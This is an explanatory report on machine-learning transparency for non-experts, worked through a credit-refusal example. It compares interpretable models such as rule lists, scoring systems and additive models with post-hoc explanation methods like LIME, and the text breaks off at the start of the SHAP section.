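# Transparency for non-experts in machine learning: interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and uncertainty estimates

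## What a non-expert needs to know about a model

Transparency in machine learning means telling people how a predictive model's makers built it, how it arrives at a prediction, and how likely that prediction is to be wrong. Many of the people who need this information are non-experts, meaning people without training in machine learning, including experts in other fields such as nurses and judges. Non-experts use models at work, supervise organisations that use them, and are affected by decisions based on them.

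An organisation can inform non-experts about a prediction in several ways. It can choose an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to prediction. It can keep a black box (a model too complicated to follow, or one whose workings its owner keeps secret) and add a post-hoc explanation of the prediction, which a separate method produces after training. It can also report how uncertain the prediction is. Which of these helps depends on what the person needs to use the prediction for.

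### How a prediction becomes a decision

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called features, and estimates an outcome that isn't yet known. In machine learning, a program works out the relation between features and outcome from past cases with recorded outcomes, so nobody has to write it down by hand. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a customer will stop paying, the output is usually a probability. The organisation using the model has to choose a threshold to turn that probability into a decision.

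In an invented example similar to the case behind the European Court of Justice's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a person applies for a phone contract. The phone company's model predicts the applicant's chance of default (failing to pay) from two facts: whether they missed a payment in the last year, which is true of 20% of applicants, and whether their debts are above twice their monthly income, which is true of 40%. The two facts are independent, so people with high debts are no more likely than others to have missed a payment. The company refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 20%.

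| Facts about the applicant | Share of all applicants | Predicted chance of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and high debt | 8% | 27% | Refuse |
| Missed payment only | 12% | 12% | Accept |
| High debt only | 32% | 7% | Accept |
| Neither | 48% | 2% | Accept |

The applicant has both a missed payment and high debt, so the model predicts 27% and the company refuses the application. The average prediction across all applicants is 6.8%.

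Even in a model this small, the effect of high debt depends on the applicant's payment history. High debt raises the predicted risk by 5 percentage points for someone who has paid every bill, and by 15 points for someone who has missed one. The 27% is a probability of default, and if it is accurate, 73 of every 100 people whom the company refuses on these facts would have paid.

### Who needs to know, and for what

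The applicant is the affected person, who has to understand the refusal, correct it if it rests on a mistake, and contest it if it seems unjustified. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) says that someone in this position typically asks "Am I being treated fairly?" and what to do differently next time. Correcting a mistake can matter more than answering either question. If the missed payment is a clerical error, the right prediction is 7% and the company should have accepted the application.

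An employee in the phone shop is a user if they see the 27% and can uphold or override the refusal. This person handles many applicants and needs to know in which cases the model is likely to be wrong.

An overseer, such as a regulator or an internal auditor, has to judge whether the company should use the model at all, which requires figures across many cases rather than one applicant's refusal letter. Of 1,000 applicants, the company refuses 80, of whom about 22 would have defaulted and 58 would have paid. It accepts the other 920, and about 46 of them default. If it lowered the threshold to 10%, it would refuse 200 people and avoid 36 of the 68 expected defaults, but also turn away 164 people who would have paid. Whether that would be an improvement is a policy question.

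*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) divides the field more finely, into six roles around a machine-learning system, and applies them to a loan application. It separates the staff who deal with applicants from the senior employees who decide how the lender acts on a score, and it includes the past borrowers whose records were used to train the model. One person can hold several roles. According to Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, people also want to know different kinds of things. A loan officer mainly wants to predict correctly who will repay. Loan applicants may care more about what the model does and where it errs, because an appeal has to address that, while auditors ask whether the model's behaviour and errors comply with the law.

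A single disclosure rarely serves the applicant, the employee and the regulator. Suppose the company writes, "We refused you because of a missed payment and high debts." The applicant can check both facts against their own records, but the employee doesn't learn when to override the model, and the regulator doesn't learn about the 58 people in every 1,000 whom the company turns away although they would have paid. A long validation report would help the regulator, but most applicants wouldn't understand it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) makes the general point that regulators and auditors need a degree of formality that can conflict with the simplicity end-users want.

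Publishing the whole four-row table would come closer to serving everyone, but people's interests differ as well as their needs. The applicant would like to know how to get a lower score, while the lender may fear that people will game a model they can read, as Tomsett and colleagues point out. The fear has some basis. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes how borrowers can improve their FICO score, an American credit rating, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. This improves the debt ratio used in the score without making them any more able to repay.

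Even people in the same position ask for different things. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex where mostly retirees live. Each participant had to decide whether an institution should adopt a system, either an algorithm that predicts employment prospects or a health wristband for the care of older people, and could question a researcher about it first. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know why anyone intended to deploy the system, while those who saw low risks asked how it worked. The group was too small to show how common each concern is, but no explanation of a prediction addresses the first one.

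### Transparency of the mechanism and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divided the ways of making a model understandable into transparency and post-hoc explanation, and others, including Mittelstadt and colleagues, adopted the division. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation gives other useful information about a model or its predictions, often without revealing how the model works.

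A model's mechanism can be transparent at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part, including every input and number, has a meaning that a person can grasp. Its training is transparent if people understand the learning procedure well enough to know, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. Anyone who can read a table can simulate the phone model, and its inputs are everyday concepts. If the company had obtained the four percentages by counting defaults among past customers, the training would be just as easy to understand.

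A model's type doesn't guarantee any of this. A person can easily simulate a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, if it has three features, but not if it has three thousand. Lipton argues that an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The path to one prediction may be short even when the whole tree is enormous, so a person affected by that prediction may need only the path, while an overseer needs the whole tree.

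A model's readable parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who takes the weight as the effect of the vaccine will draw the wrong conclusion.

Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. A second model may write a justification in words, or a picture may highlight the parts of an image to which the prediction is most sensitive. A local explanation describes how the model behaves near one particular case, and an explanation by example points to similar past cases. All of these let an organisation keep a complex and accurate model. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, without access to the workings of their brains, but Lipton warns that such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers, for example,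 have credited decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the stated virtue disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Such an explanation may lack faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare most post-hoc methods to simplified models in science, which are useful to experts who know where the simplification stops being accurate. Lay readers usually do not know this. For example, the phone company accepts the 12% of applicants who have a missed payment but no high debt. An applicant told only about the missed payment could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that a missed payment always leads to refusal.

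Lipton did not regard the division between transparent models and post-hoc explanations as absolute, since some post-hoc methods try to recover the importance of a model's own parameters. Neither approach is generally better for non-experts. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for combining explanation methods, notes that a transparent model can fail to meet its recipient's need, as can a plausible post-hoc explanation.

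### How the model was made and what it did in one case

Both of Lipton's families concern a model that already exists, but a company can also disclose how the model was made. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, call this procedural transparency. Their examples are releasing code, details of the training data, and model cards, which are short documents on a model's purpose and test results. They contrast it with algorithmic transparency, which exposes the model's behaviour and which they think should include estimates of uncertainty. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean an understanding of the training procedure, but this report uses Bhatt and colleagues' meaning from here on.

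For the phone company, procedural transparency would cover which past customers the model learned from, how the company tested the percentages, and who chose 20% as the threshold. Algorithmic transparency would cover the 27% and the two facts that produced it. The overseer relies mainly on procedural transparency. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) argues that a readable model adds to what documents about its development provide, because visible weights make faults in performance or fairness easier to find.

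The affected person needs some of each. In its guidance to organisations, *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, similarly separates process-based explanations, about how an organisation designed and governed a system, from outcome-based ones, about a particular decision. The guidance also names three audiences: staff who use the system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors or other outside reviewers. It recommends giving affected people, among other things, the data used in the decision, so that they can challenge an incorrect entry, and a way to contact the team that carries out human reviews. The contact details don't explain how the model computes 27%, but an applicant who finds an error in the record needs them to report it.

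### Feeling informed and being able to act

People who receive an explanation often feel that they understand a model when they do not. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* with 107 online participants who played private lenders. A black-box model predicted each borrower's risk of default. Participants looked at a table of loan requests and predictions, then at a version with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Their average self-rated understanding rose from 4.33 to 4.75 on a seven-point scale. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict and got an average of 2.66 right, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their results, their average self-rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they had any explanation.

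The gap has not closed since. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports a growing body of research in which people misinterpret explanations, for instance by assuming that an explanation of one prediction applies to the whole model.

A person can also understand a true explanation and still be unable to use it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets over the limit and owns a home fit to live in, either of which disqualifies them. A language model, given the rules, explains that their assets are too high. The family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, but the agency refuses again because of the home.

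Arunkumar V had 20 language models explain refusals to test how often a true explanation fails to show the person how to reverse the decision. The refusals came from seven sets of rules, some from American benefit programmes and some from software access control. Among refusals with more than one reason, 17,859 explanations gave at least one true reason in full. In 37% of these, the person would still have been refused even after changing any or all of the facts cited. This is not an estimate of the rate among real applicants, because the study deliberately selected refusals with more than one reason. It does show that checking whether an explanation is true is not enough to tell whether the person could reverse the refusal by acting on it.

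The phone applicant is better placed, because the refusal depends on both facts and removing either would reverse it. Without the high debt the prediction drops to 12%, and without the missed payment it drops to 7%. The applicant can pay down the debt today, but a genuine missed payment stays on the record until the year has passed. An explanation that cites only the missed payment is true, but it gives the applicant no option except to wait. If the record is wrong, however, the missed payment is the more useful fact to mention.

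### Measuring understanding by what people do

Since self-ratings are a poor guide to understanding, many researchers measure it through behaviour. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that user behaviour, not the modeller's intuition, should define what counts as interpretable. Experiments commonly use three measures.

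Simulation tests whether a person can predict a model's output. The researcher describes a case and asks the person what the output will be, or how it would change if one fact were different. For example, a phone applicant who understands the model will predict that someone with high debts and no missed payments gets a contract.

Error detection tests whether a person notices when the model is wrong, which demands more than simulation does. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed the measures in 32 papers, argue that an explanation derived from a model can show people what the model does, but cannot by itself show where it fails. To recognize the failures, people need knowledge of the task from another source. The employee in the phone shop may know exactly how the model produces the 27% and have no reason to doubt it until the applicant shows a letter proving that the missed payment was the bank's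 mistake.

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and rejecting it when it is right is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish appropriate reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance in general. Someone who accepts every output of a model that is right nine times in ten will usually make good decisions, but without exercising any judgement. Even so, building trust in the model was a goal in 26 of the 58 papers that *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) examined, and understanding the model was a goal in 16. Objective measures of appropriate reliance are much rarer. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results going back to 2018 and found 22 studies that used them, 20 of which had novices as participants.

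All these studies need cases in which the researcher knows the right answer. An employer who wanted to measure appropriate reliance in the phone shop would not know the right answer for the refused applicants, who matter most, because the company never finds out whether they would have paid.

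## Interpretable models and what they cost in accuracy

The phone company's four-row table is about as simple as a model gets, but each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of rows, so a table with ten facts needs 1,024. Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models stay readable with more facts than a table can. For each, a person chooses the form of the model, and an algorithm finds the version that best fits past cases. Researchers disagree about how much this restriction reduces accuracy.

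### Rule lists

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, read from the top until one fits the case. Most algorithms that learn rule lists are greedy, meaning that at each step they add whichever condition helps most. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that a greedy method may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

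Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that finds the best possible list by a stated measure. The measure, which should be as low as possible, is:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The constant λ (lambda) is the penalty added for each rule. At λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it removes errors on at least 1% of the training cases. Suppose a three-rule list misclassifies 33.5% of cases and a four-rule list 33.0%. With the penalties included, their totals are 0.365 and 0.370, so the shorter list is better. For the same reason, every rule in the best list determines the prediction for at least 1% of the cases.

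Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and rules out many without checking them. Later rules can't undo the errors of earlier ones, so if the errors and penalties of the first two rules already exceed the total for the best complete list so far, the algorithm discards every list that starts with those two rules. Once it has checked or discarded every list, the best one it has found is provably the best for the training cases and the candidate rules supplied. This doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on new people.

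Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. The result has three rules and a default:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
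4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply this list and find fault with it. It openly uses sex as a predictor. It also predicts no arrest for a woman of 20 with three prior offences, but predicts an arrest for the same woman at 21. A judge who reads the list can decide whether that difference makes sense.

A single rule reproduces all of the phone company's decisions: refuse applicants who have both a missed payment and high debt, and accept everyone else. But CORELS would not learn this rule from repayment records. Most people in every row of the table pay, so the rule list with the fewest errors predicts that everyone will pay, and it is wrong about the 6.8% who default. Adding the refusal rule would raise the error rate to 10.5%, because 73% of the people it refuses would have paid. A lender that considers a default worse than a lost customer has to weight the two errors differently.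 Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS could be extended to do this, but they don't extend it themselves. The alternative is a model that gives probabilities and lets the lender choose the threshold for refusing applicants.

### Scoring systems

A scoring system assigns a small whole number of points to each fact, and the reader adds them up. Medicine has hundreds of these, including CHADS2, which estimates the risk of stroke. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A score of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and a score of 6 means 18.2%.

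A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS2. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, developed RiskSLIM, an algorithm that chooses points from data. It minimises the logistic loss, which is large when a model gave a low probability to what then happened, plus a penalty of λ for every feature with non-zero points. In the version Rudin describes, the points must be whole numbers from −10 to 10.

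As a shortcut, analysts often fit a logistic regression, a standard model whose weights can be any number, and then round the weights. According to Rudin, this tends to produce inaccurate models. Ustun and Rudin add that rounding can damage calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events occur. RiskSLIM avoids rounding, but its search is hard. *FasterRisk* (2022) names scaling to larger problems as RiskSLIM's main weakness and offers a method that returns a collection of scoring systems.

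One RiskSLIM model estimates the risk that a person will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another point if there are many more, a point for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts a point for release at 40 or older.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
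| Predicted risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%.

The phone company could also use a scoring system that gives 2 points for a missed payment in the last year and 1 point for debts above twice the applicant's monthly income. The formula risk = 1/(1 + e^(4 − score)), where e is about 2.718, converts the score into a probability of default.

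| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of default | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Decision at the 20% threshold | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

The applicant scores 3, so the predicted risk is 26.9% and the company refuses. The card also shows what would change the decision. If the applicant pays the debt down below twice their monthly income, the score falls to 2 and the risk to 11.9%. If the missed payment is a clerical error, correcting it brings the score to 1 and the risk to 4.7%. The applicant can work this out without asking the company, and can see that a longer employment history would make no difference.

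The card gives people whose only risk factor is high debt a 4.7% risk instead of the original table's 7%, so among 1,000 applicants it predicts about 60 defaults instead of 68. This difference matters if the company uses the predictions to set money aside for unpaid bills, but it doesn't affect any applicant, because all four decisions are the same.

A readable card also shows the shop employee what the model leaves out. If the phone applicant starts a well-paid job next week, the employee can see that the score doesn't include it. By contrast, Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS, a commercial risk score American courts use in bail and parole decisions, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime.

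Rudin argues that if applicants can game a published scorecard, as some lenders fear, its designers probably did a poor job, because improving a credit score should mean becoming more creditworthy. That is a reasonable aim, but a company that has only two facts about an applicant can't easily achieve it.

### Additive models

The card treats debts of 2.1 and ten times monthly income the same. An additive model can score them differently because it has a curve for each feature instead of a fixed number of points. To make a prediction, the reader takes one number from each curve, adds them to a constant, and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped formula like the card's. Statisticians have used these models, known as generalised additive models, since the 1980s.

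The explainable boosting machine (EBM), from Microsoft Research, is a modern version. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how it learns. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain in the current predictions, and adds the result to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all the features repeatedly. Each tree uses only one feature, so it changes only that feature's curve. The algorithm repeats the process on different samples of the data and averages the curves. The finished model is a set of lookup tables, so nobody needs to look at the trees.

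Separate curves can't fully capture an effect that depends on another feature. The EBM algorithm therefore searches for pairs of features that matter in combination and adds a term for each pair. The phone table shows why this can help. A model without pair terms could start with a constant of −3.9 and add 1.9 for a missed payment and 1.3 for high debt. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) then gives a risk of 2% for applicants with neither, 7% for those with only high debt and 12% for those with only a missed payment, matching the table. For applicants with both, the total is −0.7 and the risk is 33%, which is too high. Adding a pair term of −0.3 for this group lowers the risk to the correct 27%.

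The curves can also come from neural networks instead of trees. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) uses a small network for each feature and each pair of features. A network with a single input can be drawn as a curve that describes it completely, even though nobody can make sense of its weights. The design also keeps the number of features low, makes the curves smooth, and can force a curve to only rise or only fall where insurers require it. Laub and colleagues report that the model predicted better than other methods in most of their comparisons.

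Because the contributions are visible, an overseer can spot features that shouldn't matter. Liyanage and Thayasivam trained an EBM to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and sex was its fourth most important feature. When they retuned the model with a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women, sex dropped to tenth. Accuracy hardly changed, with AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) going from 0.929 to 0.928. Other features can still stand in for sex, so the lower rank doesn't prove that the model is fair.

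### When a readable model stops being readable

As Lipton argued, a model's form alone doesn't make it easy to follow. Most obviously, it can have too many terms. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, while COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin believes COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it, but people would still make mistakes entering the data. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

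A person may need only a small part of a long model to understand a decision about them, as with a large decision tree. In Rudin's example, a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of hundreds of conditions, such as having four bad past trades, so a single condition is enough to explain a refusal. But an applicant who meets two conditions and fixes only the one named in the refusal letter will be refused again, like the family in Arunkumar V's public housing example.

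Another problem is that an interpretable model may use features nobody understands. One of Liyanage and Thayasivam's datasets contains European card payments with anonymised features. Their EBM detects fraudulent payments very well, with an AUROC of 0.983, and all its curves can be read. But a cardholder whose payment was blocked would learn nothing from the curves, because they wouldn't know what the features represent.

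Interactions also make a model harder to read. Twenty features form 190 possible pairs, and each pair needs a two-dimensional chart instead of a curve. EBMs can include combinations of three features, but the standard overview doesn't show them. Weights can also mislead readers, as in Lipton's flu example. When two features are closely correlated, models with very different weights can predict equally well.

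Avoiding all of these problems makes it possible to follow a model, though only experiments can show whether non-experts actually understand it better.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age, income or number of arrests. Rudin argues that when such data are properly prepared, logistic regression and rule lists often perform about as well as neural networks and large collections of decision trees.

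Part of the evidence comes from Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, which used messy records, some from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the researchers find and correct errors in the data, which led to much bigger improvements, so interpretability increases accuracy in a project like this. The most accurate models at the end were simple ones.

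A second example is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted as well as the black boxes.

The best-known example compares COMPAS with the three-rule CORELS list. COMPAS is expensive and secret, while the list is free and fits on a business card. On test cases from Broward County, the list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, and according to Rudin the two make similar proportions of each type of error. This result is damaging for COMPAS but is weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so matching it doesn't show that a rule list can match the best modern algorithm. The two models may also tie at about 66% because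 the records contain little information about who will be arrested. Angelino and colleagues partly answer the first point by finding that random forests, which combine many decision trees, did no better than CORELS on these data.

Rudin also explains why published research might exaggerate the benefits of complex models. Journals and conferences favour new methods that beat old ones by a wide margin, so researchers have little reason to tune the simple methods they compare against. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity.

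Accuracy is only part of Rudin's argument, which also holds that post-hoc explanations can't be fully faithful to the black box they describe.

### Why a simple model is often among the good ones

Rudin offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate simple models exist, and credits its formal version to work with Semenova and Parr. The argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy on a given dataset is within some chosen distance of the best.

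A limited number of past cases can't single out one correct model, so many different models fit almost equally well. Very different algorithms often reach similar accuracy on the same data, which Rudin takes as a sign of this. If the set of good models is large and varied, some of them are probably close enough to a simple function that the simple function would fit well too. An accurate, interpretable model would then exist, although finding it may take a lot of computing.

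For example, suppose the phone company has records on 1,000 past customers, 320 of whom had only high debt. The table predicts about 22 defaults in that group and the card about 15. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so the company has no firm grounds for choosing the table. With 100,000 records, the predictions would be about 2,240 and 1,520, and the actual number of defaults would clearly show which was more accurate.

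Rudin's argument for simple models is strongest when data are scarce or outcomes are hard to predict. Rudin qualifies its important steps with "probably". If a large dataset has a strong, complicated pattern, there may be no simple model that is close to the best in accuracy. The argument also depends on what counts as close to the best. Rudin compares models with boosted trees, which combine many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. If someone develops a better kind of model, a simple model that used to be close to the best may no longer be.

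### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Tabular foundation models are a newer and better kind of model, but they are black boxes. They are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table with some known outcomes, they predict the missing ones without further training.

TabArena, a continually updated benchmark, compares them with older methods. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. Methods get an Elo rating, as chess players do, based on how often they beat one another. A 400-point lead means an expected win on 91% of datasets. The scale is set so that random forests with default settings score 1,000.

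Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) include the full ratings as of October 2026 in *TabAbax*, a report on their own foundation model. The table below shows each older method at its strongest, with tuned settings and several versions combined. LightGBM and CatBoost are boosted trees. The last column gives the average gap to the best method on each dataset.

| Method | Readable form | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets | Gap to best method |
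|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | No | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

The EBM's rating implies that it would beat LightGBM on about 29% of datasets. The figure is about 34% for classification, which includes yes-or-no questions like the phone company's, and about 11% for regression, where the task is to predict a quantity. The ratings reflect only how often each model wins, but the last column suggests that the EBM trails boosted trees by a modest margin and the best foundation model by a large one.

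Some of the boosted trees' advantage comes from tuning. With default settings, the EBM rates 1,192 and LightGBM 1,184, although CatBoost reaches 1,361. A single tuned EBM rates 1,220, and combining several makes the result harder to read. The gap is unlikely to come from poor tuning of the readable model, which Rudin complains about, since the EBM's own developers supplied the range of settings to try.

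These results are less favourable to EBMs than the figures their supporters usually quote. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a comparison from the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that contains the EBM. The EBM has an AUROC of 0.928 for predicting income, against 0.927 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree method. The two tie at 0.981 on card fraud, and the EBM leads by 0.898 to 0.851 on heart disease. With only three datasets, chosen by the EBM's own developers, this comparison is much weaker evidence than the one on 51 datasets chosen by independent researchers.

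*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) suggests that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, which single-feature curves and pairwise terms can't represent, but remain competitive on small tables. Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best in regression.

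*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared the foundation model TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, the strongest of the conventional methods, on 14 credit-default datasets. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers more accurately on 13. Interpretable models tied with black boxes in FICO's 2018 competition, but that was before tabular foundation models existed.

The foundation models' lead on TabArena may overstate their advantage in practice. TabArena uses only datasets that researchers can fairly split at random into training and test cases, whereas a lender trains on last year's customers and predicts next year's. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes predictions across time and across separate groups. The best foundation model leads LightGBM by 279 points on BeyondArena, compared with 547 on TabArena, which lowers its expected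 share of wins from 96% to 83%. BeyondArena doesn't include an EBM.

The other reason is Rudin's objection to benchmarks in general, which is that they use fixed data and so don't measure the gains that come from reading a model and correcting the records. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't fully support the claim that readable models are as accurate, because a company could use a readable model to clean up its data and then train a black box on the corrected data. On current evidence, readable models are usually less accurate on tabular data. The gap is often small compared with boosted trees and larger compared with the best foundation models.

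### A ban on unnecessary black boxes

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company that sold a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model existed could be held accountable for something like false advertising. Developers would lose the income from licensing secret models, so Rudin suggests paying them a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. Rudin accepts that the rule could discourage useful commercial work if governments applied it too widely.

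"Equally well" is hard to define. If any measurable advantage justifies a black box, the ban will have little effect, because foundation models will now provide one in most cases. If regulators allow readable models to be slightly worse, they have to decide how much worse, and the limit may differ between phone contracts and parole.

Rudin's second, weaker proposal avoids this. Organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The phone company would report that its card wrongly refuses 58 of every 1,000 applicants and accepts 46 who default, alongside the same two figures for the black box. A regulator could then judge whether the improvement in accuracy justified the secrecy. The company would also have to seriously try to build a readable model, which takes work. Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce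 very compact models take significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, extra time for analysts and computers costs less than a flawed model.

### Images and language

The case for readable models is much weaker when the data are not in a table. A photograph has millions of pixels, none of which means anything on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin agrees that, for such data, deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy and interpretability is harder to define.

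Rudin's group has tried to build some interpretability into image models. Their network learns typical parts of each kind of object, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To classify a new photograph, it finds the parts that look most like the learned ones and adds up the similarities. A person can see which parts it matched, and those matches determine the answer. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports the same for many other image methods.

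These networks are only partly readable, however. A viewer can see that the model matched one bird's throat to another's but not how it calculated the similarity, because a large neural network does that step. A person therefore can't follow the whole process from input to prediction the way the phone applicant can with the card. There are even fewer interpretable options for language. No rule list, scoring system or additive model can answer a customer's question or summarise a contract, so an organisation that wants software for these tasks has to use a black box.

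## Explaining a black box after the fact

If the phone company replaces its table with a neural network, nobody can find the reasons for a refusal by reading the model. Anyone with access to the network can still give it made-up cases and record its predictions, and many post-hoc explanations start this way. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the network has learned exactly the table's four predictions, 27%, 12%, 7% and 2%, and the applicant sees none of them. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations would each explain the same refusal to this applicant differently.

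### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which describes a black box's behaviour near one case with a small linear model. It relies on the idea that a complicated curve looks almost straight over a short enough stretch.

The analyst supplies the black box, the case, and a list of parts of the case that people recognise, such as the words in a document or patches of a photograph. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case by switching off random parts, and collects the black box's prediction for each copy. It gives each copy a weight of e^(−distance²/width²), so that copies close to the original count most. It then fits a linear model that uses only a few of the parts, with the coefficients that minimise this total:

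sum over all copies of: weight × (black box's prediction − linear model's prediction)²

The person sees the coefficients, usually as a short bar chart. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the doctor sees that sneezing and a headache count toward the prediction while the absence of fatigue counts against it. Explaining one prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

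For the phone applicant, each of the two facts can be on or off, so there are only four possible copies. If each change halves a copy's weight, the linear model that fits best is, in percentage points:

predicted risk = −2.4 + 16.7 for a missed payment + 11.7 for high debt

The refusal letter would show bars of 16.7 for the missed payment and 11.7 for the debt. The linear model gives the applicant a risk of 25.9%, close to the real 27%. It gives people with neither problem an impossible risk of −2.4%, but they count least in the fit because they differ most from the applicant.

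The bars depend on the width, which the analyst chooses. If all four copies count equally, the bars are 15 and 10. If only the closest copies count, they approach 20 and 15. The applicant would not know that the company had made this choice.

### SHAP and Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses Shapley values from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Shapley values were originally a way to divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds, and SHAP treats the features as the players.

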